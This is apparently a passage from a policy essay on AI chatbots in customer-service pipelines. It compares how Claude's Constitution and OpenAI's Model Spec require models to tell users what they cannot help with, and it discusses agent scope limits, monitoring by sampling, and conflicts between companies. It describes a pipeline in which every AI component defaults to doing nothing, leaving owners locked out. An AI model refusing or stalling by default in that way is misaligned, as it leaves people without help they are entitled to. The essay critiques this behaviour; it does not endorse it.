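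A single model can sometimes break a loop by admitting that it can't help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, lists several things Claude should do by default regardless of what the operator (the business using the model) has told it. One is to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere".

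This limits what a business can do to keep customers away from its staff. An operator may restrict Claude to questions about deliveries, but Claude should still tell a customer with a billing problem that it can't help with that. It is less clear whether Claude would also have to reveal a phone number that the operator doesn't want to give out. Askell and Carlsmith tell it to accept restrictions that have a plausible business reason, but not to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests.

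OpenAI has a similar rule. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* says a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly. Developers can't override this rule, although the model may still keep confidential information to itself. OpenAI doesn't say that the purpose is to let the user look elsewhere, but its examples often have that effect. When someone asks a recipe app's assistant for sports news, the recommended reply is that the assistant's expertise is in cooking.

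OpenAI also gives developers wide freedom to restrict their products, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. That is reasonable for a recipe app, but competition does little to protect someone locked out of an account, who can't take years of photographs to a rival company. Losing 2,000 customers out of 100 million would also hardly affect the company that locked them out.

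OpenAI has stricter rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The agent and the user should agree on what the agent may do, including a time after which it stops until the user approves more work. Any other agents it calls on must keep to the same terms. If the agent can't finish the task within those terms, it should tell the user. An agent that followed these rules could still fail, but the user would find out.

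A chatbot that followed either company's rule would tell the 2,000 owners that it couldn't unlock their accounts. But it would probably still offer to open a ticket, because its instructions don't mention that the ticket is bound to close. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or the safeguards outside the model. The company running the chatbot could fix this by adding one sentence to its instructions, explaining that tickets need a reply from a verified account. The chatbot could then warn owners not to wait 14 days for a ticket that will close anyway.

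A referral is useful only if it names someone with the authority to decide the case, such as an ombudsman. Otherwise, even if the email provider and the phone company both used AI systems that followed these rules perfectly, the customer with the stolen phone would get clearer explanations but still go round the same loop.

Developers can at least test for this duty. OpenAI has released a set of scenarios for checking whether its models follow the *Model Spec*. In a similar scenario, a simulated customer could say that the phone is gone, and developers could check whether the model says it can't help or sends the same link again. This would test only one model, but for behaviour that matters only because the model is part of a pipeline.

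### Three obstacles to judging the whole

A pipeline is hardest to judge when nobody can see all of it. OpenAI says its rules describe "the model, not the entire product", and Askell and Carlsmith say more detailed guidance for Claude's work in larger systems will probably follow. CIP doubts that people would want a model that could see everything around it. Such a model would need access to a lot of private information, and a thief who deceived it could do more damage.

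Separate organisations could reveal much less and still find some traps. The email provider would only have to publish that account recovery requires a working phone number, and the phone company would only have to publish that its recovery requires a working mailbox. Thieves would learn little from this, since anyone who tries to recover an account discovers these requirements. Somebody would still have to compare the two statements. A regulator could do this for the largest companies, and an AI assistant with access to a customer's settings could do it for her, warning her before her phone was stolen that each account could be recovered only through the other.

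Pipelines also change constantly. Zhao points out that some developers release new models weekly or even daily, while traditional safety certification can take years. Zhao proposes rechecking only what depends on the part that changed. If the company replaces its chatbot, it can keep its results for the fraud classifier and repeat only the checks that rely on the chatbot.

But a trap can get worse without a new release. A phone company might start reassigning old numbers after three months instead of a year, and more people would get trapped even though the company that locked their accounts had changed nothing. Restoring the previous version of its chatbot wouldn't help them.

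Monitoring might miss these people too. If one conversation in 10,000 came from a trapped customer, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a reviewer who checked that conversation for factual errors would find none. Listing every account that has been locked for over a month would work better. The company could run this same check every week even if it replaced components often, whereas a test designed for one component may need rewriting when that component changes.

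The remaining obstacle is that the people involved want different things. The minimum condition avoids part of this conflict because it requires that everyone get a decision but doesn't specify what the decision should be. Someone still has to choose how many thieves the company will let in for the sake of the owners, and how much it will spend on telling the two apart, because no test of the pipeline can settle those questions.

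Developers have rules for conflicts within a single model. OpenAI's models, for example, should default to doing nothing when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. That default is sensible for one model facing a dangerous request, but it would be a poor rule for a whole pipeline, because if every component does nothing when in doubt, the account stays locked. Askell and Carlsmith recognize this danger for Claude and warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

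A senior manager can resolve a dispute between a company's fraud team and its support team, but only a law or a contract can resolve one between companies. The law or contract doesn't have to specify who is right. For example, the eight-week limit for British financial firms sets a deadline for the answer without dictating the answer.
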